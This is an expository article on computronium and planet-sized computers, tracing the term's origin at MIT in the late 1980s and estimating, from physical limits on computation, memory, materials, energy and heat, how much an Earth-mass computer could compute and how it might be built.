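# Computronium and the planetary mind: how fast and how large a planet-sized computer could think

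## What computronium is and where the idea came from

Computronium is hypothetical matter arranged to compute as well as that amount of matter can. Physicists and computer scientists use the word when they ask how much computation the laws of nature allow, and science-fiction writers use it for what a very advanced civilisation might turn its unused planets into. A planet-sized computer has an older name, the Jupiter brain. A planetary mind is a mind running on such a computer, or a system that acts as one mind. An Earth-sized body is easier to reason about than Jupiter, which is mostly hydrogen and helium. It has a mass of 6 × 10^24 kilograms, mostly rock and iron, and a radius of 6,371 kilometres.

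### A machine of identical cells

The word "computronium" goes back to a real piece of hardware. In the 1980s Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus, working in the Information Mechanics Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), designed machines to run cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of identical cells, each holding a small value. At every tick of a clock, all the cells update their values by the same rule, which uses only a cell's own value and those of nearby cells. Simple rules can simulate flowing gases and growing crystals. To simulate a different substance, the programmer changes the rule without changing the wiring.

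Their machine CAM-8 spread such a grid over a three-dimensional mesh of processors running in lockstep. Each processor stored its share of the cells in ordinary memory chips and looked up each new value in a table. Toffoli (2020), in *Curriculum Vitae*, dates the work to 1987–1993 and writes that the architecture "embodies the concept of programmable matter". Sophia Chen writes in the American Physical Society's newsletter that he and Margolus coined that term in 1991 to describe CAM-8.

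The journalist Ivan Amato used the word "computronium" in *Science News* on 17 February 1990, in an article titled "Computronium" and subtitled "The 'Element' That Imitates". The word is usually dated to his later article "Speculating in Precious Computronium", published in *Science* in August 1991. Wiktionary's entry for *computronium* quotes a sentence from the 1990 article, in which Toffoli thinks of CAM-8 as computronium, a flexible "element" that can mimic every other element and particle, real or imagined. CAM-8 was still a design then. Toffoli had signed a contract for its construction in 1989 with DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the first working units date from 1992.

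Margolus may also have coined the word. In the 1991 article, quoted by Leitl (2002) in *RE: Post Singularity Earth*, he imagines an automaton with parts the size of atoms or molecules, "a kind of computing crystal with all parts participating in the computation", and calls a lump of it pure computronium. He used the word again in a 1992 book of papers from a 1989 nanotechnology conference. The Foresight Institute's *1989: The Conference That Started a Field* lists him among the speakers. If he said "computronium" in his talk, he used it some months before Toffoli's remark in *Science News*. The two men shared a laboratory, and there is probably no record of which of them said it first. Bradbury (2002), in *Computronium*, tentatively but wrongly credited the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas with inventing the word in May 1999, nine years after Amato had put it in print.

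Margolus writes that DARPA cancelled all its parallel-processing projects before the group could build a CAM-8 large enough for the simulations it really wanted to run.

### A medium or an optimum

Toffoli was describing a uniform medium that becomes whatever the program makes of it. Such a medium need not be especially good at computing. CAM-8, for example, used ordinary memory chips. In his 1992 chapter, Margolus instead described the making of ever smaller computers as a refining process that concentrates the computing power already present in the laws of physics, and he asked whether anyone could achieve "100% pure 'Computronium'". On this reading, purity comes in degrees, and computronium is matter at maximum purity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word that way in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Wiktionary cites for the second sense, matter in the configuration that is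 optimal for computation.

The two senses came into conflict on a mailing list in May 2002, when a member asked for a definition and another posted one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky defined computronium as matter transformed into a computer of the maximum physically achievable efficiency, so what qualifies depends on how advanced technology is. Even a computer made of sliding molecular rods would probably be too crude, since each basic part needs hundreds or thousands of atoms. Leitl rejected this definition outright. He wrote that computronium is a generic term for a number of molecular cellular automata, that it consists only of ordinary matter and need not be optimal, and that it is "not a moving target in design space".

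Leitl's version of the history is only half right. Margolus, whom he names as the originator, had been writing about purity and refinement ten years earlier. Bradbury copied an earlier definition into the same discussion from a glossary by the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, which attributes it to Leitl himself. That definition covers any matter that supports computation, especially artificial substances suited to doing so efficiently, and does not mention cellular automata.

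The second sense is the useful one for a whole planet, because the aim is to find the most that a planet's worth of matter could compute. The first sense still suggests what the inside might look like. When a list member asked whether Leitl had coined the word, Leitl (1998) answered with a passage from Margolus, who expected the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future to be great crystalline arrays of identical elements. Identical elements are easier to design, build, test and control. If a computation needed irregularity, engineers would "put the irregularities into the program, not the hardware". Margolus thought that a small chunk with molecule-sized elements would have more memory and processing power than all the world's computers of the time combined.

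Tightly packed ordinary hardware is not computronium in either sense. The transistors in a silicon chip occupy roughly the top micrometre of a wafer about 775 micrometres thick, so well over 99 per cent of the silicon only supports them. Stacking chips closer together gives more computing per cubic metre, but each chip keeps its factory layout, and most of the mass still does no computing, whereas every part of Margolus's crystal computes.

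### Best by which measure?

"As well as that amount of matter can" needs a measure, and computers have several.

The unit of information is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether a light switch is up or down. An operation is one elementary change of state, such as flipping the switch. In a processor, an operation happens each time a logic gate, a tiny circuit that combines bits, switches once.

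Work is serial when each step needs the result of the one before. Baking bread is serial because the dough has to rise before it goes into the oven, and a second baker does not shorten the wait. Work is parallel when the steps do not depend on each other, as when a roomful of volunteers stuffs envelopes.

Throughput is the total number of operations per second, summed over all the parts of a machine. A supermarket raises its throughput by opening more tills, even though no cashier scans any faster. Latency is the time a signal takes to get from one part to another, like the delay on a satellite phone call. Bandwidth is the amount of information a link carries per second. A lorry full of hard disks has very high bandwidth but also very high latency.

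A design that does well on one of these can do badly on another. Suzanne Gildert based an objection on this in Gizmodo's *Why Computronium Is Really Unobtanium* (2011). A serial problem runs best on one large core (a single processing unit) and a parallel problem runs best on many small ones, so no fixed arrangement of matter is best for both. Matter that could rearrange itself for each task would need a program to control the rearranging, and the cleverer that program was, the more time the machine would spend reconfiguring itself instead of working on the problem. Whoever wrote the program would also have to know in advance which problems were coming.

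Bradbury had seen the same difficulty nine years earlier and was less troubled by it. He thought computronium would always be "semi-optimized special purpose hardware", which its owners would keep rebuilding as their interests changed. It is sometimes worth designing and building the ideal architecture for a problem before running the computation, but sometimes the general-purpose machine already at hand would finish first. Rebuilding also takes time and energy, and some designs need rare elements.

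Gildert's argument seems to rule out a computronium that is best at everything, but it still allows for matter that does as well as possible by a stated measure, such as operations per second per kilogram or the speed of a single chain of steps. That narrower definition is enough to estimate the performance of a planet-sized computer.

### Jupiter brains and Matrioshka brains

The planet-sized version took shape on the Extropian mailing list, a 1990s email forum for people who expected technology to carry humans far past their present limits. Its members were unsure where they had got the idea. In *Re: Meme trace*, Sandberg (1999) pointed to Keith Henson's idea of converting Jupiter's mass into computers that would run copies of Henson, and guessed that the novelist Olaf Stapledon had been the first to suggest a planet-sized mind. Bradbury reported in the same thread that Henson claimed no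 ownership. That left Perry Metzger as the probable source of the name, since another member remembered him using it. This attribution rests on people's memories and a process of elimination, and Sandberg (1999) called Metzger only the "likely" source in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a review he finished that December.

By then people on the list were making numerical estimates. A typical one, in a May 1999 message titled *RE: Jupiter brain substrate*, is for a sphere 100,000 kilometres across, with a tenth of its mass used for molecular computers that run at 10^14 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) per cubic centimetre. The sphere has a volume of about 5 × 10^29 cubic centimetres, so the total is 5 × 10^42 MIPS, for which the message gives a round figure of 10^43, with about a second of signal delay. An Earth-sized sphere has roughly 1/480 of the volume, so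 the same assumptions give it 10^40 MIPS. The calculation multiplies computing density by volume and does not account for power or cooling.

Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, declared the Jupiter brain obsolete. He argued that a body the size of Jupiter cannot use all the power of a star without melting, and that a mostly solid one would spend most of its energy pumping coolant, because friction adds up over such distances. The pumping claim is hard to judge without a design, but the melting claim is easy to check. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and a computer that used all of it would have to radiate the same amount as heat. A Jupiter-sized surface would have to be at about 18,000 kelvin to do that, roughly three times the temperature of the Sun's surface. An Earth-sized one would have to be at about 60,000 kelvin.

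Bradbury's alternative was the Matrioshka brain, a set of computer shells nested around a star like Russian dolls. The innermost shell runs on direct starlight. Each shell beyond it runs on waste heat from the one inside and is cooler, until the outermost is not much warmer than the space around it. Bradbury put the range at roughly 3,000 kelvin down to 10, with very different materials and architectures at different temperatures.

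A Matrioshka brain would have far more power available than a planet-sized computer. An Earth-sized planet in Earth's orbit intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, one part in two billion of what a complete shell around the Sun would catch. But signals could cross the planet much faster. Light covers the Earth's diameter in 42 milliseconds, but takes nearly 17 minutes to cross a shell as wide as Earth's orbit, more than 23,000 times as long. A Matrioshka brain therefore suits work that splits into pieces that rarely need to communicate. If the pieces must communicate often, that is a reason to prefer a planet.

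Sandberg's review describes this trade-off in general terms. It covers the limits on how densely matter can hold processors and memory and how fast the parts can switch, as well as signal delays and energy needs. Its appendix sketches three large designs, including a planet-sized one called Zeus. Since a single processor can only get so small and so fast, further growth has to come from many processors working in parallel, much as the human brain gets powerful results from slow parts. Spreading the processors out makes them easier to cool, but it also makes them harder to supply with energy and lengthens signal delays.

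Sandberg also noticed that the faster a computer's parts run, the more steps they complete during a given signal delay. A processor that takes a billion steps a second, which is slower than the one in an ordinary laptop, takes 42 million steps while a signal crosses the Earth.

That bears on another argument from the list, about whether a Jupiter brain would outcompete 10^30 separate one-gram minds with about the same total mass. One side held that the small minds would have to cooperate flawlessly to compete with a rival that could decide alone. This assumes that a planet-sized computer would have a single mind, which is far from obvious when a signal would take tens of millions of computing steps to cross it. So for an Earth-sized body of computronium, we need to find out how much it could compute given the limits of power and cooling, how fast it could think compared with a human, and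 how far its parts could act as a single mind.

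## How much computing a kilogram of matter could do

Computronium computes "as well as that amount of matter can", which only means something if physics sets a maximum. The maximum speed is usually derived from energy, because quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with a given energy can change. A kilogram of any matter has a rest energy of mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives a maximum speed for a kilogram, and so for a planet. That maximum is about 300 billion times what matter made of ordinary atoms could reach.

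### From energy to operations

Margolus returned to the subject in 1998, this time with Lev Levitin of Boston University. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, they asked how soon a system can reach a state that a measurement could distinguish with certainty from its starting state. Physicists call two such states orthogonal. A bit that has flipped from 0 to 1 is the simplest case.

A quantum state is a combination of components, each with a definite energy. Each component can be pictured as a clock hand that makes E_n/h turns per second, where E_n is its energy above the system's lowest level and h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. The hands all start out pointing the same way. The length of their sum, with each hand weighted by its component's share of the state, measures how much the state still resembles the original. When the hands cancel to zero, the new state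 is orthogonal to the original.

Hands can only cancel if some of them have turned, and turning takes energy. The proof makes this exact with an inequality that holds for every angle x from zero upward:

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

After time t, each hand's angle is 2πE_n t/h. We substitute this into the inequality and average over the blend. The cosines and sines average to the horizontal and vertical parts of the sum, which are both zero when the hands cancel. The angles average to 2πEt/h, where E is the mean energy. The inequality becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t is at least h/(4E).

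The fastest case is an equal blend of two states, one at the lowest energy and one at 2E. The phase of the first stays fixed while the phase of the second makes half a turn in a time h/4E. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, showed that only a two-level state of this kind reaches the limit.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd of MIT applied the theorem to an imagined "ultimate laptop", a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre that uses all its rest energy to drive logic gates. Its top speed is 4E/h, or 4 × 9.0 × 10^16 divided by 6.6 × 10^-34, which is about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Splitting the energy among more gates makes each gate slower in proportion, so the total does not depend on the design. A computer with the Earth's mass, 6 × 10^24 kilograms, could perform about 3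 × 10^75 operations per second.

### Why papers print different formulas

Other papers print 2E/h or E/h instead of 4E/h. Mostly they are counting different things.

A system can flip back and forth between two states at a rate of at most 4E/h, but it can move through a long series of distinguishable states only half as fast. Margolus and Levitin proved that in an exact cycle of N states, each step takes at least (N − 1)/N times h/2E, which equals h/4E for two states and approaches h/2E as N grows. Lloyd uses 4E/h because the basic logic gates flip bits and undo themselves when repeated, and he notes that operations with more states run at half the rate.

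The formula is E/h when E is the highest energy in the blend of energies instead of the mean. Simply dividing an energy by Planck's constant gives the same expression, as in the limit named after the mathematician Hans Bremermann, mc²/h, or 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. Bremermann derived it in the 1960s by asking how much energy it takes to communicate a bit. Lloyd reports that critics faulted Bremermann for misreading the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

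One discrepancy is an error in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017), which states the theorem with a minimum time of h/2E, twice as long as the two-level state takes. The discrepancies matter little for a planet, because the three formulas put an Earth mass between 8 × 10^74 and 3 × 10^75 operations per second.

### A computer like an explosion

To reach Lloyd's figure, a computer has to turn all its matter into energy and control that energy. Lloyd calculated that the laptop's memory would then be radiation and plasma at about 590 million kelvin, and compared it to a thermonuclear explosion. The computer would also make errors and have to get rid of them as heat. Even with one error in 10^10 operations, a one-litre computer would radiate 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun.

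The same physics creates worse problems for a planet-sized computer. If an Earth mass were converted to radiation within the Earth's present volume, the radiation would push outward at about 1.7 × 10^20 pascals, more than 400 million times the pressure at the Earth's centre and far too much for gravity to contain. The error rate would also have to be lower, roughly one in 10^17, because volume grows faster than the surface through which the heat escapes.

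Gravity may lower the limit even for a machine that holds together. Gambini, Porto and Pullin argue in *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* that no clock can be perfectly accurate, and that the resulting uncertainty spoils quantum computations. For the ultimate laptop, their limits are a thousand times lower than Lloyd's for parallel work and a billion times lower for serial work. Their argument depends on untested ideas about quantum gravity.

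### Memory

A region of limited size and energy has a finite number of distinguishable quantum states, so it can hold only a finite amount of information. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein worked out the maximum, which is proportional to energy times radius. In Sandberg's version, it is 2.6 × 10^43 bits per kilogram per metre of radius, or about 10^75 bits for the Earth.

Ordinary matter comes nowhere near the Bekenstein bound. By Sandberg's figures, the bound would permit 4 million bits in a single hydrogen atom. Brown and colleagues estimated in *Complexity, action, and black holes* (2015) that a modern hard drive falls short of it by a factor of 10^28. A second limit, the holographic bound, depends only on surface area and is looser. Bekenstein wrote in *Quantum Information and Quantum Black Holes* that it allows a device a centimetre across to hold 10^66 bits and is "too liberal for the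 present and foreseeable technology".

The Bekenstein bound is so loose because it includes all the energy in the mass, and in ordinary matter almost all of that energy is in the nuclei and stores no information. Only a black hole reaches the bound. Lloyd's method, which fills the available space with radiation, gives a stricter limit of 2 × 10^31 bits for the laptop. Scaled up to the mass and volume of the Earth, this is about 10^56 bits, or 10^19 times less than the Bekenstein bound, and it assumes that the planet has already turned into radiation and is exploding.

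Denser matter could hold more bits per cubic centimetre. Sandberg considers two kinds found in stars. In the compressed matter of white dwarfs, a pattern of two carbon isotopes might store 10^29 bits per cubic centimetre. The nuclear matter of neutron stars might store at most 10^40, if it can form stable structures. It is unclear whether either could also process information. A computer with the mass of Earth could not use them anyway, because keeping matter that compressed takes the gravity of a star.

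The extreme case is a black hole. One with the Earth's mass would have a radius of 9 millimetres and hold about 1.4 × 10^66 bits. If its energy were spread evenly among them, each bit could flip 2.4 billion times a second, and a signal could travel halfway round the hole in less time than one flip takes. No other arrangement keeps its parts so close together, which helps with work in which each step depends on the one before.

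*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) explains that a black hole computer's result would emerge only in the faint radiation from the evaporating hole, and only after half its lifetime. An Earth-mass hole would last about 6 × 10^50 years. It would also have no way to remove its errors, so it could tolerate no more than about one error in 10^65 operations. Reilly and Lloyd find it hard to imagine, even in principle, how anyone would program one.

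### Matter that stays solid

A planet-sized computer that stays a planet has to compute with atoms and chemical bonds. The best-known estimates for this kind of computing come from the engineer Eric Drexler, who designed computers built with molecular precision. Sandberg describes Drexler's proposal for a memory made of a carbon chain, in which a hydrogen or fluorine atom at a given carbon stands for 0 or 1. Including packing and the devices that read it, this memory needs about 10 atoms per bit. DNA uses 32, and one molecular switch that Sandberg cites uses 29. The Earth has roughly 10^50 atoms, so at Drexler's density it could store about 10^49 bits.

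Molecular parts can switch at most about 10^15 times per second. Beyond that, Sandberg writes, the energy involved exceeds that of the bonds and the system starts to break up. Planck's constant times 10^15 per second is 6.6 × 10^-19 joules, slightly more than the approximately 6 × 10^-19 joules needed to break a strong covalent bond. If all 10^49 bits switched at that rate, the planet would perform 10^64 switchings per second. Lloyd's own figure for ordinary matter, with one bit on every nucleus, is 10^40 operations per second per kilogram, or 6 × 10^64 per second for the Earth.

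Three factors account for nearly all of the gap between 10^64 and 3 × 10^75. An average atom in the Earth has a rest energy about 7 billion times that of a chemical bond. Using ten atoms per bit lowers the smaller estimate by another factor of ten, and estimating the rate as E/h instead of 4E/h lowers it by a factor of four. Lloyd's limit is high because it assumes that a computer can use energy that chemical reactions cannot release.

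Even 10^64 switchings per second is too high, because it multiplies the density of the best memory by the speed of the fastest switch, which are different devices. A fluorine bit is durable but slow to rewrite because changing it means breaking a bond. The molecular computer Drexler designed uses sliding rods and takes about a nanosecond to switch, because its speed depends on the speed of sound in diamond. If each such switch takes a thousand atoms, an Earth made of them would perform about 10^56 switchings per second. The 10^64 estimate also ignores heat. If every switching erased a bit at room temperature, the planet would give off 3 × 10^43 watts, nearly 10^17 times as much as the Sun.

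### Does energy limit speed at all?

The physicist Rolf Landauer distrusted this style of argument. Sandberg quotes him joking that anyone with a napkin and a lunch can pass off E = h/t as a fundamental limit, and that "the trouble begins when people publish their napkins." The criticism is fair to Bremermann's limit, which is little more than an energy divided by h. Margolus and Levitin proved their limit, but the proof concerns the time a system needs to reach an orthogonal state, and Lloyd had to assume that each logic operation takes at least that long.

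In 2017 Stephen Jordan, then at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, showed with a theoretical counterexample that this assumption is false. His design takes a program of G gates and adds a counter that records how many gates the machine has applied. In quantum mechanics the counter can behave like a particle sliding along a track with G marks. Jordan spreads the particle into a wave about as wide as the whole program, and adds idle steps at both ends so that the wave starts before the first gate and finishes after the last. As the wave slides along, the machine as a whole changes gradually, passing through only about three orthogonal states however many gates there are.

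Such a broad wave has very little energy, so the number of gates per second per joule grows in proportion to G, without an upper limit. The timing of each gate is very uncertain, but all the gates share the same uncertainty, so they still happen in the right order. In Jordan's worked example, the machine gives the right answer at least 88 per cent of the time.

Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, gives an example in which a single quantum bit beats the Margolus–Levitin limit by using states that are not orthogonal. The theorem also assumes that the forces acting on the system stay constant. Hörnedal and Sönnerborn, in *Closed systems refuting quantum-speed-limit hypotheses* (2023), proved that no bound of this type holds for every system once the forces can vary. Most real quantum gates work by varying the forces.

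So 3 × 10^75 is not a strict ceiling on logic operations, but that doesn't mean a planet could exceed it. As the program grows, Jordan's machine needs less energy but runs no faster. Making it faster as well would require strengthening the interactions between its parts in proportion to G or even G². He suggests that a cap on interaction strength might be enough to restore a speed limit, though nobody has proved this. In matter made of atoms, chemical bonds provide roughly that cap. It is also an open question whether his scheme can tolerate noise.

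Jordan also suggests deriving a limit from how closely bits can be packed and how fast signals travel. Two neighbouring bits cannot interact in less time than light takes to travel between them. With 10^49 bits in the Earth's volume, neighbours are about half a nanometre apart, and light crosses that distance in 1.6 × 10^-18 seconds. The planet could therefore perform at most about 6 × 10^66 operations per second. This limit is several hundred times higher than the molecular estimate of 10^64 and hundreds of millions of times lower than Lloyd's figure. Jordan's objection therefore weakens the molecular estimate much less than Lloyd's, because the molecular estimate does not rely on rest energy.

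Nasr (2026), in *A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables*, reaches a similar view of large systems by a different argument. A system's total energy grows with its size, so in a large system it is a poor guide to how fast any one part can change. The relevant limit is how quickly an influence can spread between neighbouring parts.

### Loose limits and tight ones

Igor Markov, a computer engineer, sorted the known limits on computing by how tightly they constrain it. In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), he observed that Lloyd's limit would allow Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor density, to continue for another 150 years, while the chip industry's own forecast was 10 to 20 years. He judged results like Lloyd's too loose to constrain any practical computer. In the chips of the time, 50 to 80 per cent of the gates did no logic and only passed signals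 along the wires, an overhead that the 10^64 estimate does not include.

David Fisher published the limit that Markov found reasonably tight in 1988. If a calculation takes T steps on one processor, a three-dimensional machine needs at least about the fourth root of T steps, however the work is divided. This is because in t steps a result can draw only on processors within t hops. There are about t³ of those, and each has done at most t steps of work, so the total is at most about t⁴ steps.

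Based on throughput alone, the molecular planet would finish a calculation of 10^64 steps in one second. But if signals move one element per step, Fisher's argument implies that the calculation needs at least 10^16 steps in a row, which would take ten seconds at 10^15 steps per second. Faster signals would shorten this time, but they can't exceed the speed of light.

### Borrowing time from relativity

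Relativity seems to offer a way around these limits. Clocks on different paths through spacetime run at different rates, so a user could take a path on which a long computation takes little of the user's own time. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, the computer has infinite time to run while the user waits a finite time, and could therefore solve problems that no ordinary computer can.

In *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, Borsten and Kim (2026) examined schemes that use relativity to give a computer more time than its user experiences, and found that quantum effects limit or defeat them. In flat spacetime, the user gains time by accelerating, but an accelerating observer finds empty space warm, and the warmth increases with the acceleration. The computer's time advantage can therefore grow only exponentially, at a rate proportional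 to the temperature the user can survive. Where general relativity alone would permit an infinite advantage, either the computer burns up while it runs or the user burns up on the way to the answer. The latter outcome depends on a proposed principle of quantum gravity that may be wrong.

This limit is extremely loose in practice. A user who can stand room temperature could in theory multiply the advantage by e about 10^14 times each second, but only by accelerating at 7 × 10^22 metres per second squared. At one Earth gravity, the computer would run for about 170 years while the user aged ten. In both cases the user ages less while waiting, but the computer's operations per second stay the same by its own clock.

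Borsten and Kim also looked at exotic memories, such as ones that encode information in a very large number of particle species. They conclude that the Bekenstein bound still holds, provided several conjectures about quantum gravity are true. They leave out users who consist purely of information, who could travel as a signal at the speed of light and so experience no waiting time.

### Is there one best arrangement?

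Under Lloyd's limit, a few fast gates and many slow ones with the same total energy can perform the same number of operations per second. The best arrangement depends on what else the machine has to do well.

A machine for serial work should be compact, with its energy concentrated in a few fast gates, and the extreme case is a black hole. A larger machine, however, can store more. Brown and colleagues point out that storage has no limit if only energy is scarce, because a fixed amount of radiation can hold more and more information as its box grows. But a bigger box also means longer delays.

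Efficiency conflicts with speed. A gate that flips in 10^-15 seconds needs at least 1.7 × 10^-19 joules by the h/4E rule, about forty times the energy of random thermal motion at room temperature. The gate need not lose that energy, but any it does lose becomes heat. Below about 2 × 10^13 flips per second, the rule requires less energy than thermal motion already supplies, so slowing the gate further brings no additional saving. Today's hardware is far from the point where this tradeoff matters. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a modern transistor dissipates about 10^-16 joules per operation, roughly 600 times the energy of a typical bond in a living cell.

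Gildert's doubt about a single best arrangement of matter is therefore right for physical as well as practical reasons. An Earth's worth of atoms could be an archive of up to 10^49 bits that rarely change, a dense mass of fast switches with much less memory, or a slower machine that wastes little energy. Any real design would have to divide the planet's atoms among these uses and use only the elements the planet contains.

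## Turning a planet's rock and metal into a computer

The estimate of 10^49 bits for a molecular Earth treated every atom in the planet as equally useful. A real conversion would start with rock and molten iron. Builders would have to extract the elements they wanted, join them into computing parts and get rid of the heat. The finished computer would also have to bear its own weight.

### The wrong elements

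Wang, Lineweaver and Ireland (2017), in *The Elemental Abundances (with Uncertainties) of the Most Earth-like Planet*, combined published estimates for the mantle and the core. By mass, the Earth is 31.2 per cent iron, 30.8 per cent oxygen, 16.0 per cent silicon and 15.1 per cent magnesium, and all other elements make up the remaining 7 per cent. Carbon is about 0.26 per cent. The uncertainty in that figure is nearly as large as the figure because most of the carbon is probably in the core, which nobody can sample.

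In *Core-mantle partitioning and the bulk Earth abundances of hydrogen and carbon*, Tsutsumi, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025) melted specks of metal and rock together between diamond tips, at up to 550,000 times atmospheric pressure, and measured how much of the carbon went into the metal. They then used models of the Earth's formation to estimate that carbon makes up 0.07 to 0.44 per cent of the whole planet, with nearly all of it in the core.

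The Earth's scarcity of carbon would limit the size of a computer like Drexler's, because his machines consist largely of diamondoid, a family of stiff, carbon-rich solids related to diamond. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, tabulated the composition of three such designs, which are between 20 and 58 per cent carbon by weight. The Earth is only 0.26 per cent carbon, so just 0.5 to 1.3 per cent of its mass could become such machines. Nitrogen is even scarcer. One of the designs, a gas pump, is 3.6 per cent nitrogen, and the planet's supply would run out once 0.09 per cent of the Earth had been turned into pumps.

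The scarcity of fluorine, which makes up 13 parts per million of the Earth, limits Drexler's carbon-chain memory in the same way. If half the bits need a fluorine atom, the supply runs out at about 5 × 10^45 bits, 2,000 times fewer than the 10^49 that the planet's total number of atoms seemed to allow.

Other materials might do instead. Freitas mentions sapphire (aluminium oxide), but the Earth has only enough aluminium to turn about 3 per cent of the planet into sapphire. He also thinks tiny machines could be made almost entirely of elements common in rock, such as silicon, iron and oxygen, though he gives no design for one. Turning the whole Earth into computronium would require compounds of such common elements, and nobody knows whether these could store a bit in ten atoms.

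### Lifting the planet apart

The most thorough way to reach the core is to remove everything above it. Carrying a kilogram from the Earth's surface to a great distance takes GM/R, or 63 million joules (megajoules), where G is the gravitational constant, M the planet's mass and R its radius. Each layer removed leaves less mass pulling on the next, so the cost falls as the work goes on. For a ball of uniform density, the layers add up to

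E = 3GM²/5R

The Earth's gravitational binding energy, the energy needed to pull all its material apart against gravity, would be about 2.2 × 10^32 joules if its density were uniform, or 37 megajoules per kilogram on average. The actual figure is slightly higher, about 2.5 × 10^32 joules, because the densest material is at the centre. All the sunlight that reaches the Earth would supply 2.2 × 10^32 joules in about 41 million years, and the Sun's whole output would supply it in about a week.

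Rebuilding the material could take even more energy than lifting it. Freitas uses Drexler's estimate that molecular manufacturing would dissipate about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product if its designers made no special effort to save energy. For an Earth mass, that comes to 6 × 10^32 joules, nearly three times the binding energy. Drexler thought that nearly reversible chemical steps might reduce this to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, so that the job would take only as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight in 110,000 years. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this. Plants, after billions of years of evolution, use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

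### Leaving the planet in one piece

Converting the Earth in place saves the energy of lifting its material away, but the interior is far too hot for molecular machinery. *Core–mantle boundary heat flow* (Lay, 2008) puts even the outermost core above 3,600 kelvin. The mantle has a mass of 4 × 10^24 kilograms and averages roughly 2,000 degrees above room temperature. At about 1,200 joules per kilogram per degree, it holds some 10^31 joules of heat. The core is half as massive but hotter, and holds nearly as much. The builders would have to remove about 2 × 10^31 joules in total, less than a tenth of the Earth's gravitational binding energy.

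Lay puts the Earth's heat loss through its surface at 46 trillion watts. At that rate, removing the stored heat would take 14 billion years, about the age of the universe. It would actually take longer, because radioactive decay inside the planet replaces roughly half of the heat that escapes.

To go faster, builders would have to pump fluid through the interior and radiate the heat from the surface. A shaded Earth-sized surface at 300 kelvin gives off 2.3 × 10^17 watts, and one at 1,000 kelvin gives off 2.9 × 10^19. The second would finish much sooner, but it could not cool the interior below 1,000 kelvin without heat pumps, which would add heat of their own. The surface also has to shed whatever heat the construction work produces:

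| Heat to remove through the Earth's surface | Joules | Time at 300 K | Time at 1,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat already in the interior | 2 × 10^31 | 2.7 million years | 22,000 years |
| Rebuilding at 100 megajoules per kilogram | 6 × 10^32 | 81 million years | 660,000 years |
| Rebuilding at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram | 6 × 10^29 | 81,000 years | 660 years |
| Launching everything, with one joule wasted per joule of lift | 2.2 × 10^32 | 30 million years | 240,000 years |

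Taking the planet apart uses more energy than cooling it, but may still be quicker than converting it in place. Material that has left the Earth can be rebuilt in orbit with radiators of any size, so only the launchers' waste heat has to pass through the planet's surface. Which method is faster depends more on the energy needed for rebuilding than on gravity. At 1,000 kelvin, if rebuilding takes 100 megajoules per kilogram, conversion in place would take about 680,000 years, compared with 240,000 for launching everything. If rebuilding takes only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, conversion in place would take about 23,000 years.

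Heat and pressure deep inside the planet are a further problem. Freitas assumes that nanorobots could reasonably withstand at most 2,000 kelvin and 100,000 atmospheres, and calculates that the Earth exceeds that temperature at a depth of about 120 kilometres and that pressure at about 210. Cooling the planet would solve only the temperature problem. About 6 per cent of the Earth's mass lies within 210 kilometres of the surface, so the builders would have to bring the rest up, work on it, and send it back down in a form that could withstand the pressure. Mixing the core's iron evenly through the planet would take roughly another 2.5 × 10^31 joules.

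### How large a solid ball can be

Sandberg estimated how much pressure diamond can take by asking when pushing two neighbouring atoms together requires as much work as breaking their bond. The bond energy is 6 × 10^-19 joules and the bond is 154 picometres (trillionths of a metre) long. Dividing the energy by the cube of the length gives a critical pressure of 1.64 × 10^11 pascals. The pressure at the centre of a ball of uniform density ρ is

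P = 2πGρ²R²/3

The central pressure of a ball of diamond would reach the critical value at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres and a mass 2.3 times the Earth's. A diamond ball with the Earth's mass would have a radius of 7,400 kilometres and a central pressure of 9.5 × 10^10 pascals, well below the critical value.

Density and radius enter the formula only as a product, so halving the density doubles the radius at which the ball fails. The volume grows eightfold and the mass fourfold, so the ball can do more computing, but signals take longer to cross it. But this assumes that the lighter material is as strong as diamond. If builders halve the density by leaving half the volume empty, the remaining diamond carries at least twice the stress, and the radius can grow by a factor of only about 1.4.

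Later experiments suggest Sandberg's critical pressure is too low for plain diamond. In 2021, physicists working at the National Ignition Facility in California reported that they had used lasers to squeeze diamond to 2 × 10^12 pascals, twelve times his figure. X-rays showed that the crystal structure had survived. Diamond becomes much denser under such pressure, so the largest possible ball would have a smaller radius than the 34,000 kilometres or so it could reach at normal density. The squeeze also lasted only nanoseconds, and theorists expect another form of carbon to be more stable above about 10^12 pascals.

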